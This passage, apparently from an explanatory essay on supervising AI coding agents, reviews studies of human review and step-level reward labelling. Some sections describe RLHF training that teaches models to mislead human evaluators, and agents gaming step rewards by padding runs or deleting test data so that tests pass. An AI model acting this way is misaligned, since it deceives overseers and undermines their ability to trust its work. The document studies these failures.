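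The developers in the interviews often treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said that reading test results was easier than reading the code. Another argued that nobody would have to read the code if people made sure the tests captured exactly what the product needed. That is a reasonable goal, but it requires people to recognise when the tests are wrong.

In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, people accepted 74% of the correct assertions but caught only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as many as they would have by tossing a coin. They were about equally confident in both cases. The researchers give the example of a function that determines whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. Its assertion compares only numbers with different values, so it skips two identical numbers, which are as close together as numbers can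 be. In a follow-up study with 10 developers, people often compared each part of an assertion with the function's description. This method can miss an error when the assertion roughly matches the description.

A test with one guest order would expose the faulty join, but only a reviewer who had thought of guest orders would run it. Counting rows is one of the few generic checks that would work here, but the reviewer might assume that a lower count meant the agent had removed some duplicates. Similarly, five of the participants' checks on the Python functions displayed evidence of a defect that then stayed in the code.

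### Fading attention

People also check less when previous work has been good. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. One said they examined a system's work at first, then handed over the task completely once it seemed to be doing a good job. Others checked less when they were in a hurry or the task didn't seem important.

The experiment gave some evidence that attention can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so chance may explain much of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite a study of four software engineers whose engagement with the agent's output declined during a task.

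Checking less is often a sensible use of time. Some participants said they would have been more careful if the tasks had mattered more. But a reviewer has little reason to stay alert during a long agent run. Someone who starts at the beginning of the pipeline run reads 136 steps before reaching the faulty edit, and most of them contain nothing to object to.

The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the developers gave the agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to check afterwards. A quick look at the end would miss more on longer tasks.

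### Training against the reviewer

The faults discussed so far were either accidental or planted on purpose. If developers use human approval as a reward, training can also make a model's mistakes harder to notice.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with earlier and much smaller models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). For the programming tasks, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded the language model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with people's judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's judgements.

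Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written each one. Training barely improved the programs, but the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

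The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions. This led the students to rely on their tests, which many of the wrong programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the student's first test.

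This result is less direct than it sounds because the programming model was trained on a substitute reward, not live human approval. In another part of the experiment, the researchers came closer to using human approval. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that had learned from real users' preferences between chatbot answers. People had three minutes to judge each answer, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% after this training. When the researchers instead based the reward on whether the output was actually correct, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

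These results are evidence that the mechanism works, but they don't show how strong it would be in a 2026 agent working for hours. The programming reward does resemble the one in the pipeline example, because both depend on a few tests that wrong code can pass.

Hiring more reviewers would not necessarily remove the problem. Suppose three reviewers judge the work independently and each has a 25% chance of catching a defect, as with the attendance lists. If training uses the majority verdict, it will penalise the defect only 16% of the time, less often than with a single reviewer. If one objection is enough, the chance rises to 58%, but correct work will also attract more false objections. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the chance will be lower than 58%, because their judgements will not be independent.

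### Where people do catch faults

People can be good at handling a defect once they have evidence of it. In the Python experiment, participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible, but this was partly due to the design, since a comment described the problem and nobody could continue until the code passed. The silent defects are better evidence. In 35 cases, a participant produced a result that revealed the defect, and they recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. Most failures came earlier, when participants had not thought of the right thing to test.

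This problem should be easier to fix than a general inability to understand an agent's work, because reviewers can run the code. A reviewer who suspects a problem with guest orders can test for it in minutes without reading 200 steps. Tools that suggest what to test could help, as could AI critics that point out possible bugs. Running the code is less useful for checking actions outside it, such as a message the agent has already sent to a customer.

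Experienced developers also change how they work to make review easier. Those interviewed broke large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and agreed on a plan with the agent before it wrote any code. One read and approved every line of important software. These habits probably catch many faults, but they give up some of the appeal of long autonomous runs, and they have limits even for careful people. Another developer said "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works" about a feature they had released after reviewing every line. They had not known the language a month earlier.

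The evidence leaves open whether experts can audit agents' work. The Python experiment had only seven advanced programmers, and Wen and colleagues used students. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied technology workers checking answers to everyday questions, not auditing code. The 17 developers in the interviews were the most experienced group, but interviews can't show how many faults they missed, and 12 of them worked for the same company. None of these studies asked specialists to audit runs of several hundred steps in a system they knew well.

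Longer runs would probably be harder to audit than single Python functions, in which even the advanced programmers missed 43% of the silent defects. But specialists would have background knowledge that the participants lacked. An engineer who maintains the pipeline might already know that guests have no customer record, and would then need only a few minutes to test the new join. A company can ask that engineer to check one important change, but to use the engineer's judgement as a training reward, it would need that judgement on thousands of attempts, across many systems the engineer does not maintain.

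## Deciding which step was the wrong one

An engineer could read all 200 steps of the pipeline run, understand every one and still not know which to mark as wrong. The edit at step 137 dropped the guest orders, but the agent made that edit because it had looked only at sample data at step 46. All the tests passed, so perhaps no step was wrong. The answer depends on the definition of "wrong", and researchers who label agent runs have used several.

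### Three meanings of a wrong step

Under the simplest, local definition, a step is correct if it is sound given the task and everything before it. Lightman and colleagues' labellers judged lines of mathematics roughly this way.

Another definition depends on how a step changes the agent's prospects. Let V be the chance that the run succeeds if the agent carries on from a given point. Then

effect of step t = V(after step t) − V(before step t)

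To estimate a step's effect, a developer could restart the run 100 times from the point before the step and 100 times from the point after it. If 30 of the first set succeed and 90 of the second, the estimated effect is +0.6. This estimate is close to the definition of credit in Zhang's survey, but it compares the step with what the agent would usually have done there, not with one chosen alternative.

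The third definition applies only to failed runs. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

To compare them, suppose that at step 60 the agent changes the pipeline to process orders in larger batches. It measures the effect, finds that the pipeline is now slower, and restores the old code at step 62. The effects in the table are invented for illustration.

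| Definition | Step 137, the faulty join | Step 60, the dead end |
|---|---|---|
| Locally correct | No, if the reviewer knows about guest orders; otherwise perhaps | Yes, a reasonable experiment |
| Effect on the chance of passing the tests in time | +0.6 | About 0 |
| Effect on the chance of a complete output | −0.2 | About 0 |
| Decisive error, if the tests define failure | No, because the run passed | No |
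| Decisive error, if the finance team defines failure | Yes, unless step 46 counts as a mistake | No |

Step 137 is wrong under some definitions and not under others, and under two of them the answer depends on who decides whether the run succeeded. People could also disagree about the dead end, though it is less contentious. A labeller who judges step 60 by its result would mark it as wrong because it made the pipeline slower. If the agent has a limited number of steps, wasting three of them also slightly lowers its chance of success.

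### The error that decided the run

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked people to find decisive errors in real logs. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents take turns working on one task. The tasks are questions that take some research on the web or in files. A program assembled 126 of the systems, and their runs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, and its runs have between 5 and 130 steps.

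Under the formal, counterfactual definition, a mistake at step t of a failed run is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed. The earlier steps stay the same, and the later ones are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If several mistakes qualify, the failure is attributed to the earliest.

Adjusting the later steps causes a problem, because if everything after the correction is also right, correcting almost any early mistake would lead to success, even a harmless one. If the pipeline run had failed and a labeller had counted the dead end at step 60 as a mistake, a literal reading of the definition could make it the decisive error. In practice, the annotators had to pick out the most severe mistakes, the ones that led directly to the failure. That is more sensible, but it replaces a formula with a judgement of severity, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge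 can be subjective.

Three experts on AI agents divided the logs between them. For each log, they named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained the mistake. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log.

When an agent failed to find something on the web, an expert had to visit the same sites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts also had to choose between mistakes by different agents in the same run, and more reading doesn't settle which of two real mistakes was worse. They settled the final labels through discussion, so the labels don't show how often two experts working alone would have picked the same step.

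Zhang and colleagues also tried to automate the job, mainly with GPT-4o. In their best method for finding the mistaken step, the model checked the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it detected. This method identified the step correctly in 14.2% of cases on average, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 7% to 9% on the Magentic-One logs, and all the methods were close to zero on the longest of these.

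These figures are a 2025 baseline from a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reached 36% with GPT-5 on 44 of the Magentic-One logs, but the two results are not directly comparable because Barke and colleagues relabelled the logs under a different rule.

### One log, two wrong steps

Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every point where an agent failed to make progress towards a correct result, then choose the critical failure, which was the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. The 44 Magentic-One logs contained 295 failures, an average of nearly seven per log with 22 in one, so annotators often had several to choose from.

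In another case, the agents had to extract information from some documents. At step 3, the agent that browses the web could not access them, and Who&When labels this the decisive error. But the coordinating agent noticed the problem and later handed the job to an agent that works with files. That agent downloaded a document, then tried to read it from a location that did not exist. Barke and colleagues identify this mistake, at step 33, as the critical failure.

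They argue that the Who&When label overlooks the agents' recovery from the error at step 3, and for someone debugging the system, step 33 may well be the more useful answer. Yet step 3 fits Who&When's definition. If the browsing agent had obtained the documents, the job would not have passed to the other agent, and the mix-up over the file would probably never have happened. Both groups read the log carefully and don't seem to disagree about what happened in it. Their answers are 30 steps apart because only Who&When's rule counts an error that the agents later worked around.

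Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 runs independently, and they report very high agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, averaged 0.89. They present this as evidence that their failure categories are clear, but they give no separate figure for agreement on which step was wrong.

### A label for every step

Training with step feedback needs more than one label per run. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The agents answered questions, did research on the web, called software tools and dealt with simulated customers. Each step got one of three labels:

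- +1 if it was correct and clearly advanced the task. Spotting and correcting an earlier error also counts.
- 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, such as following a valid link to a page that turned out to be missing.
- −1 if it was wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action without changing anything important.

The neutral label is for exploratory steps. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often doesn't know its environment's constraints in advance and has to find them by trial and error. The dead end at step 60 would probably get a 0.

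They propagate the label for an error, so every later step that depends on the mistake also gets −1 until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. In the pipeline run, a labeller who knew about the guest orders would give −1 to step 137. The agent's later runs of the tests on the new join might also get −1, although the agent should run the tests after changing the code.

Two experts labelled each run independently and gave the same label to 89.1% of the steps. The formula for kappa is

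kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.767, which implies that the annotators would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. They achieved roughly three-quarters of the agreement possible beyond that.

This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The runs averaged eight or nine steps. Pilot studies had shown that annotators became less consistent on the complicated tasks, so Fan and colleagues gave them official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without the models' suggestions, their labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. Some of the agreement between the original annotators could still come from seeing the same suggestions.

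The propagation rule also affects the 89.1% agreement rate, because it means the labels on different steps aren't independent. Once two annotators agree on where an error began, they will agree on many later steps almost automatically, but if they disagree about that, they may differ on a whole series of steps. Even so, at the same rate of disagreement, annotators would dispute about 22 steps in a run of 200.

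Fan and colleagues found that language models had particular trouble judging neutral steps. The researchers suggest that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses something it found.

### Good work with a bad result

Judging how an agent worked seems harder than judging its results, even when people have a detailed marking scheme. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. For each run they wanted an outcome label, which records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and a process label, which records how well the agent worked given what it could control. If an agent finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login, it fails on outcome but can still get full marks for process.

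At least two people judged each of 106 runs, after practising on ten others and with a list of criteria for every task. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on outcome. On process, it was 0.45 for simple verdicts and 0.36 when the researchers converted scores into a pass or fail, with the cutoff at 80% of the points. The scores themselves differed by an average of 21 percentage points. Because people judged whole runs, these results don't show how well they would agree on single steps. The kappas also aren't directly comparable with those from AgentProcessBench, because the labels and tasks differ.

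Fan and colleagues carry an error forward to the steps that depend on it, whereas Rosset and colleagues design their criteria to be independent, so that an agent doesn't lose points repeatedly for one early mistake or obstacle. Suppose an agent picks the wrong flight at step 5 and then books it flawlessly. Propagating the error makes the booking steps wrong because they depend on the wrong flight, while independent criteria deduct points for the choice but may still award them for the booking. Both approaches are defensible, but they would give the booking steps opposite training signals.

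### Tracing back from a failing test

The wrong step is easier to identify in coding runs, because a failing test gives annotators a definite place to start. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this approach to label more than 3,000 runs of coding agents. For a failed run, the annotator uses the test output to find the step that produced the error. They then look for the earlier decision that led to that step, and keep working backward until they reach steps without errors or a cause unrelated to the agent's decisions. The earliest decision in this chain is the critical step.

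The annotators also had the reference solution and could enter the environment to check what had happened. Each annotator labelled all the runs of a given task, so they came to know the task well. Two people labelled the same 15% of runs, and their agreement on the critical step had a kappa of 0.73. With this much help, missing information probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels still involve interpretation, especially in long runs that mix exploration with changes.

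The pipeline run has no failing test for an annotator to start from. CodeTracer's annotators treat a run that passes all its tests as successful and mark only the steps that did not contribute to the solution. They would label step 60 as trial and error, because the agent undid it, and leave step 137 unmarked.

If the annotator started from the finance team's complaint instead of the failing test, they would trace the missing orders to the join at step 137, and then to the assumption that every order has a customer. They would then have to decide whether looking at the sample data at step 46 was an error or a sensible step whose result the agent later misused.

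### What each rule would teach

None of these studies used its labels as the reward to train an agent. Li and colleagues gave agents a diagnosis of their failed runs as a hint for another attempt, which raised the success rate, but they caution that this doesn't establish a general training signal. We therefore have to infer what an agent would learn under each rule from how the rule assigns blame.

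If training penalised only the critical step found by backward tracing, an agent would learn to be careful with early decisions that are hard to undo. That would be useful, since early errors can ruin a whole run, but the agent would not be penalised for overlooking ten later signs of the problem. CodeTracer's annotators mark ambiguous steps, such as a partly correct fix, as incorrect by default. This makes labelling easier, but training an agent on these labels could discourage useful partial progress. Penalising trial and error in successful runs would discourage experiments like the one at step 60.

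Barke and colleagues' rule gives an agent more room to experiment. The agent could make mistakes without penalty as long as it recovered, so training would favour recovery, but it might also tolerate careless work that the agent usually manages to repair. The label for a step would also depend on what happened afterwards. The same wrong assumption would count as the critical failure in a run where the agent never noticed it, but go unpenalised in a run where an error message happened to expose it.

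Both rules start from how the run ended, which MONA's overseer must ignore. If an agent deleted the guest orders from the test data at step 120 and then passed the tests, there would be no failure to trace, so neither rule would penalise the deletion.

Labelling every step avoids this if the labeller judges each one on its merits, but the developer still has to turn the labels into a reward. Adding them up would reward an agent for padding its run with easy, correct steps. Rewarding the share of correct steps could teach it to give up early. Fan and colleagues found that the weakest of their five models solved the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop on difficult tasks before making more mistakes.

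A reward based on the change in the chance of success would barely penalise the dead end but would favour the faulty join, as Zhang's measure of credit does.

### Carelessness and real disagreement

Some disagreement comes from people overlooking things. Annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after seeing an automatic verifier's scores and reasoning. One annotator had approved a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier flagged a cheaper car that was visible in the results. The annotator said the experience had made them more cautious about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

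The same information barely reduced disagreement about process. The number of runs on which the two annotators disagreed about process fell from 29 to 28, while the number for outcome fell from 22 to 18. Annotators may have deferred to the verifier on some points, and these totals could hide changes in both directions. Still, the comparison suggests that most disputes about process were not about facts that one annotator had missed, since the information should have reduced those disputes.

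The other studies suggest the same, though none separates the two causes. Who&When's experts were unsure of up to 30% of their labels even though they were reading carefully, and the two labels for the Magentic-One log were 30 steps apart because of the rules. Carelessness probably explains much of what a single reviewer misses, but much less of the disagreement between two careful reviewers.

With written rules and good reference material, people can reach a kappa of 0.7 or 0.8, at least on fairly short runs or when a failing test shows where to start. Zhao and colleagues' reviewers also agreed often, with the help of a shared draft. But high agreement shows only that people applied a rule the same way. They could apply a rule just as consistently if it taught the agent something its developers didn't want.

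Annotators' random slips would largely average out in training, like the random errors Christiano and colleagues allowed for, but the choice of rule for assigning blame would push every label in the same direction. Hiring more annotators would not settle whether step 3 or step 33 was to blame, because the developer has to decide what counts as blame before labelling starts.

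## Step scores produced by machines

A developer who has decided what counts as a bad step still has to judge every step of every attempt, which in the earlier example meant 102,400 steps per update. People can't read that much, so researchers have looked for ways to score steps by machine. A program can finish the run again from each step, compare attempts that passed through the same situation, use the probabilities that a language model gives to certain words, or ask a model whether the step helped. Most of these scores measure progress towards the final result, so they can speed up training without improving the agent's conduct.

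### Finishing the run from every step

*Math-Shepherd* (2024) replaced human labels in mathematics with scores computed from repeated attempts. A model receives a problem with a known answer and the first few lines of a solution. It finishes the solution several times, and a program checks the answers. The share of correct answers becomes the score of the last line the model received, and these scores serve as training labels for a process reward model. The score can be wrong about that line, because a model sometimes reaches the correct answer after a bad line or a wrong answer after a good one.

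For an agent, the continuations are expensive. Suppose a run has 200 steps, the agent finishes it 8 times from each step, and 100 steps remain on average:

200 steps × 8 continuations × 100 remaining steps = 160,000 extra steps

That is 800 times the length of the run. Scoring all 512 attempts in one update this way would take 82 million steps. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) reports that each rerun of a coding agent costs nearly one dollar, so scoring one trajectory would cost almost $800.

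Even then, the scores are rough. If the true chance of success is 50%, an estimate from 8 continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 25 points. A step that raises the chance of success by 10 points would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

Many systems also can't return to an earlier state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. A developer can copy a coding agent's container after each step, but can't do this with a customer's inbox.

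Like the measure of credit in Zhang's survey, the continuations would also give the faulty join a high score.

### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

GRPO already makes several attempts at each task. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses them to score steps without any extra runs. The method, GiGPO, searches the attempts for states that occur more than once, such as the same room with the same objects in it. It then compares the actions that the agent took from that state:

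advantage of a step = A + ω × (G − average G) / standard deviation of G

A is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt, and ω is a weight. G is the final reward, discounted so that an early success counts more than a late one. The average and standard deviation cover all actions taken from the same state.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with GiGPO. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, success rose from 66.3% with GRPO to 86.3% with GiGPO. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it rose from 59.1% to 66.1%. A successor, GraphGPO, connects the states from all attempts in a graph and scores each step by how it relates to successful end states. It reached 88.6% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop. For HGPO, which refines the grouping, its own paper reports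 92.8% and 71.5%.

States recur in ALFWorld because a household has few rooms and the agent has few commands. Long coding attempts rarely share a state, so the second term of the formula is usually missing.

The comparison also needs some attempts to succeed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, sampled attempts by an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model on several long tasks. Of these, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet human annotators and a judge model found useful signals, such as valid execution or measurable progress, in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. A method that relies on final rewards can't use those signals.

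Luck can also distort step scores when there are few attempts. Suppose five attempts reach the same state, one takes an unusual action and succeeds, and the other four fail. Ignoring the discount, the unusual action gets a step advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2.0, based on a single success. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* reports that rare but lucky actions can receive overly large advantages in this way, and that training then oscillates in its late stages.

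### Reading progress from a model's probabilities

TRACE, the method by Tao and colleagues that credits a search agent for making the correct answer more probable, needs neither repeated states nor successful attempts. After each tool call, a fixed copy of the original model reads the record so far and assigns a probability to each token of the correct answer. The average negative logarithm of these probabilities, plus a small constant, is the remaining gap d. Then

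credit of a step = log(d before the step / d after the step)

A step that reduces the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 scores 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 scores only 0.02. Both reduce the gap by 0.1, but the first closes half of it. A step that leaves the gap unchanged scores zero, and one that widens it gets a negative score.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, training with TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2 to 35.6 and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are measured against the same models before training, so they include any improvement that ordinary outcome rewards would have produced.

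TRACE needs a known answer to compare against. A search question may have one, but a coding task usually has many valid solutions, as Wang and colleagues point out. If an agent correctly sped up the pipeline with an edit that looked nothing like the reference solution, the probability of the reference text might hardly change.

Oh and colleagues derive a score that needs no answer, only the probabilities from a model before and after reinforcement learning:

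progress advantage = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

In the training objective, the constant β controls the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If training raised the probability of an action from 20% to 60%, the score is 1.10β. If training lowered it from 30% to 10%, the score is −1.10β. The score provably equals the advantage exactly when the trained model is the best possible one under that objective, even if the environment responds randomly, but real models fall short of this. The earlier model must also be neither too similar to the trained model nor too different from it, or the ratio of their probabilities mostly reflects something other than the quality of the action.

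Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts, predict whether an attempt had succeeded, and locate errors. It did better than existing general reward models. But the researchers picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which probably makes the results look better than they should, and these experiments don't show what would happen if an agent trained on the score. The score also reflects whatever the earlier training rewarded, including faulty work that passed the tests.

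*Self-Credit* (2026) assigns credit using text written by the model being trained. When the history grows too long, the model writes a summary that cites the most important turns. Training then compares the citations in successful and failed attempts and strengthens the advantages of the cited turns. The method beat other reinforcement learning methods on search and research tasks, but it relies on the agent to identify its own important steps, and the agent in the pipeline run did not recognize that step 46 mattered.

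### Asking a model whether a step helped

A developer can also train a separate process reward model for agents. *AgentPRM* (2025) does this with temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each step's estimated value towards the next step's estimate, so the agent doesn't have to finish the run many times from every step. *AgentPRM* reports being more than eight times as compute-efficient as the methods it was compared with. The reward model still has to learn from runs in the relevant kind of environment.

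Fan and colleagues skip this training. They use a decision model, which answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Theirs is Jev, a closed commercial model from TypeSafe AI. After each attempt, it receives the task, a list of actions and results, and the final outcome. For every step, it answers whether the step made progress towards completing the task. The answers then adjust the usual advantage:

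advantage of a step = A + w × (p − average p) / standard deviation of p

Here p is the probability that the step made progress, and w is a weight. The average and standard deviation are those of p across every step in the group of attempts, and the standard deviation is never set below 0.1. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, a step with a p of 0.8 gets +1.5 and a step with a p of 0.1 gets −2.0, both multiplied by w. This scoring works even if all the attempts fail.

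| Training method | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 59.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 | 66.1 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 | 73.8 |
| GRPO with decision model | 90.0 | 72.2 |
| GraphGPO with decision model | 94.0 | 75.9 |

Scoring the 128 attempts in one update took about ten seconds and cost about 12 cents, which is less than a human first pass costs for a single step.

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the same decision model and tested what information to give it and what question to ask it. They did not tell it the outcome, and they limited attempts to 30 actions on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop.

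| What the decision model saw | Question | ALFWorld success (%) | WebShop success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used (GRPO alone) | None | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| The run up to the action | Will the task succeed? | 79.0 | 67.7 |
| The run up to the action | Did the action help? | 78.3 | 66.6 |
| The whole run | Will the task succeed? | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| The whole run | Did the action help? | 82.9 | 71.4 |

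When the decision model could see the whole run and was asked about success, it gave every action nearly the same score, because all the actions in a run share its ending. Actions that completed part of the task scored only 0.05 higher than actions that did nothing. When the model was asked whether the action helped, the difference grew to 0.36.

Seeing the later steps also corrected some of Jev's misjudgements. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to heat a mug and then put it in a cabinet, but it first put the mug away cold. Given only the run so far, Jev scored this mistake at 0.79 and opening the microwave three steps later at 0.20. Given the whole run, it scored the mistake at 0.60 and opening the microwave at 0.76. When Jev chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, far fewer than the agent trained on its scores. This supports the old assumption that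 judging is easier than doing, at least for household tasks.

The gains over GRPO are less certain than they appear in the tables. Liu and colleagues copied their GRPO results from the GiGPO paper. Fan and colleagues trained their own GRPO baseline, which scored 66.3% on ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% in the GiGPO paper, so a weak baseline may account for part of their gain. The evaluation episodes also differed.

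A judge that sees only the run up to the action resembles the overseer in MONA, who must ignore an action's later effects. When asked whether the action helped, this judge kept about half of the gain on ALFWorld and two-thirds on WebShop. This suggests that step scores can keep some of their benefit even when the judge ignores the results. But Liu and colleagues also added the outcome reward to every step, so an action that prepared a later cheat could still earn credit.

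They don't show whether the method works for software engineering. A judge could correctly answer yes when asked whether the edit at step 137 helped make the pipeline faster.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually evaluate step scores by training an agent with them and measuring the agent's success, but that success also depends on every other choice in the training setup. *QVal* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Merler et al., 2026) tests the scores directly. For each situation, it checks whether a scoring method ranks the possible actions in the same order as their Q-values. An action's Q-value is the average final reward if a strong reference model takes over after that action.

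One comparison of 21 methods from seven families, run in four environments with six open-weight models, found that simple prompts consistently did better than recent methods from the literature. This fits the later results with decision models, which also amount to asking a question. But Q-values come from the final reward, so they also miss anything the reward doesn't measure.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can find the step that made a run fail. Wang and colleagues collected 102 failed coding runs, averaging 51.7 steps, and two annotators labelled the earliest decisive error in each with good agreement (a kappa of 0.78). In a sample of 30 runs, they corrected the labelled step and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This shows that the labelled steps mattered, though correcting a different step might also have worked.

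The TrajAudit system first hides tool output that contains neither code changes nor signs of an error. A language model then reads the failing test and predicts which phase went wrong. Another model searches the shortened record, opening hidden output as needed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step where the run went wrong in 52.0% of runs, compared with 24.5% when the model read the whole record. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found the exact step in 55.9% of runs and came within three steps in 70.6%, but its explanation of the error matched the annotators' in only 45.9%.

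Without the initial guess from the failing test, accuracy with Claude fell from 52.0% to 34.3%, and the pipeline run has no failing test to provide one. Wang and colleagues also kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because several failures could have several causes. Accuracy would probably be lower on messier runs.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that records each agent's inputs and outputs. The best method found the decisive step in 33.3% of runs, or 30.3% without rerunning parts of the task to test its guesses. It was given the correct answer to each task, and without that, its accuracy fell to 27.6%. A model given the answer but not the agents' inputs or the description of the system found the step only 17% of the time.

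These runs were often shorter than the coding runs. *ReCast* (2026) gives an average of 25.1 steps for 175 of them. The annotators' independent labels also agreed less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64. Their rule was more complicated, because they had to blame the point where failure became inevitable. If one agent invented a fact and a second agent was supposed to check it but didn't, they blamed the second agent's step.

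Both results are well above the 14.2% from the original Who&When tests, though the data and rules differ, and newer models may do better still. At 56% accuracy, a penalty meant for the decisive error would fall on the wrong step in 44% of failed runs. Random mistakes could average out in training, but systematic ones would not, such as consistently blaming the step where an error message appeared instead of the step that caused it.

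### What agents learn from step scores

An agent trained on step scores learns to raise them, and one simple way is to add steps that look like progress. If a judge gives 0.1 points for every sensible step and 1 point for completing the task, twenty extra rounds of reading files and rerunning tests would earn more than completing the task.

Fan and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced their decision model with a rule. The rule gave 0 to a step that was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 to any other step. The agent soon stopped taking actions with no effect, but it looked around, checked its inventory and examined objects more often, since these counted as having an effect. After 60 updates, it completed 11% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37% under plain GRPO and 72% with the decision model. They trained each version only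 once for this comparison, but the differences are large.

The decision model caused a different problem on WebShop. An untrained agent often buys the wrong product, so its purchases got low scores while its searches got high ones. Training on these scores taught the agent to browse more and buy less, even though each score was reasonable on its own. To fix this, Fan and colleagues compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. They could spot the problem before training because they knew which actions complete a shopping task. A developer may not know which actions complete a 200-step coding task.

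An agent can also use one step to set up a later reward, as in the MONA example where it deletes guest orders from the test data. If the deletion raises the chance of passing from 30% to 80%, repeated continuation credits it with +0.5. A judge shown the whole run and asked whether the deletion helped may also score it highly, because it did help.

The agent could even create a problem to earn points for solving it. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell describe a simulated bicycle whose rider earned points for moving towards a goal but lost none for moving away. The rider learned to go round in small circles. A coding agent could similarly break a feature and repair it, if it gained more points for the repair than it lost for the damage.

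### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is to make every loss cost as much as the matching gain earns. The developer gives each state a potential, Φ, which is a number for how promising that state looks. The bonus for a step is the change in potential:

bonus for step t = γ × Φ(state after step t) − Φ(state before step t)

The discount, γ, is the same one that training applies to later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the share of the pipeline's requirements that the code currently meets. If the agent breaks a feature and Φ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the agent loses 0.2 in reward. Repairing the feature earns back the 0.2, so the agent gains nothing overall.

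The same cancellation happens over the whole trajectory:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T − Φ₀

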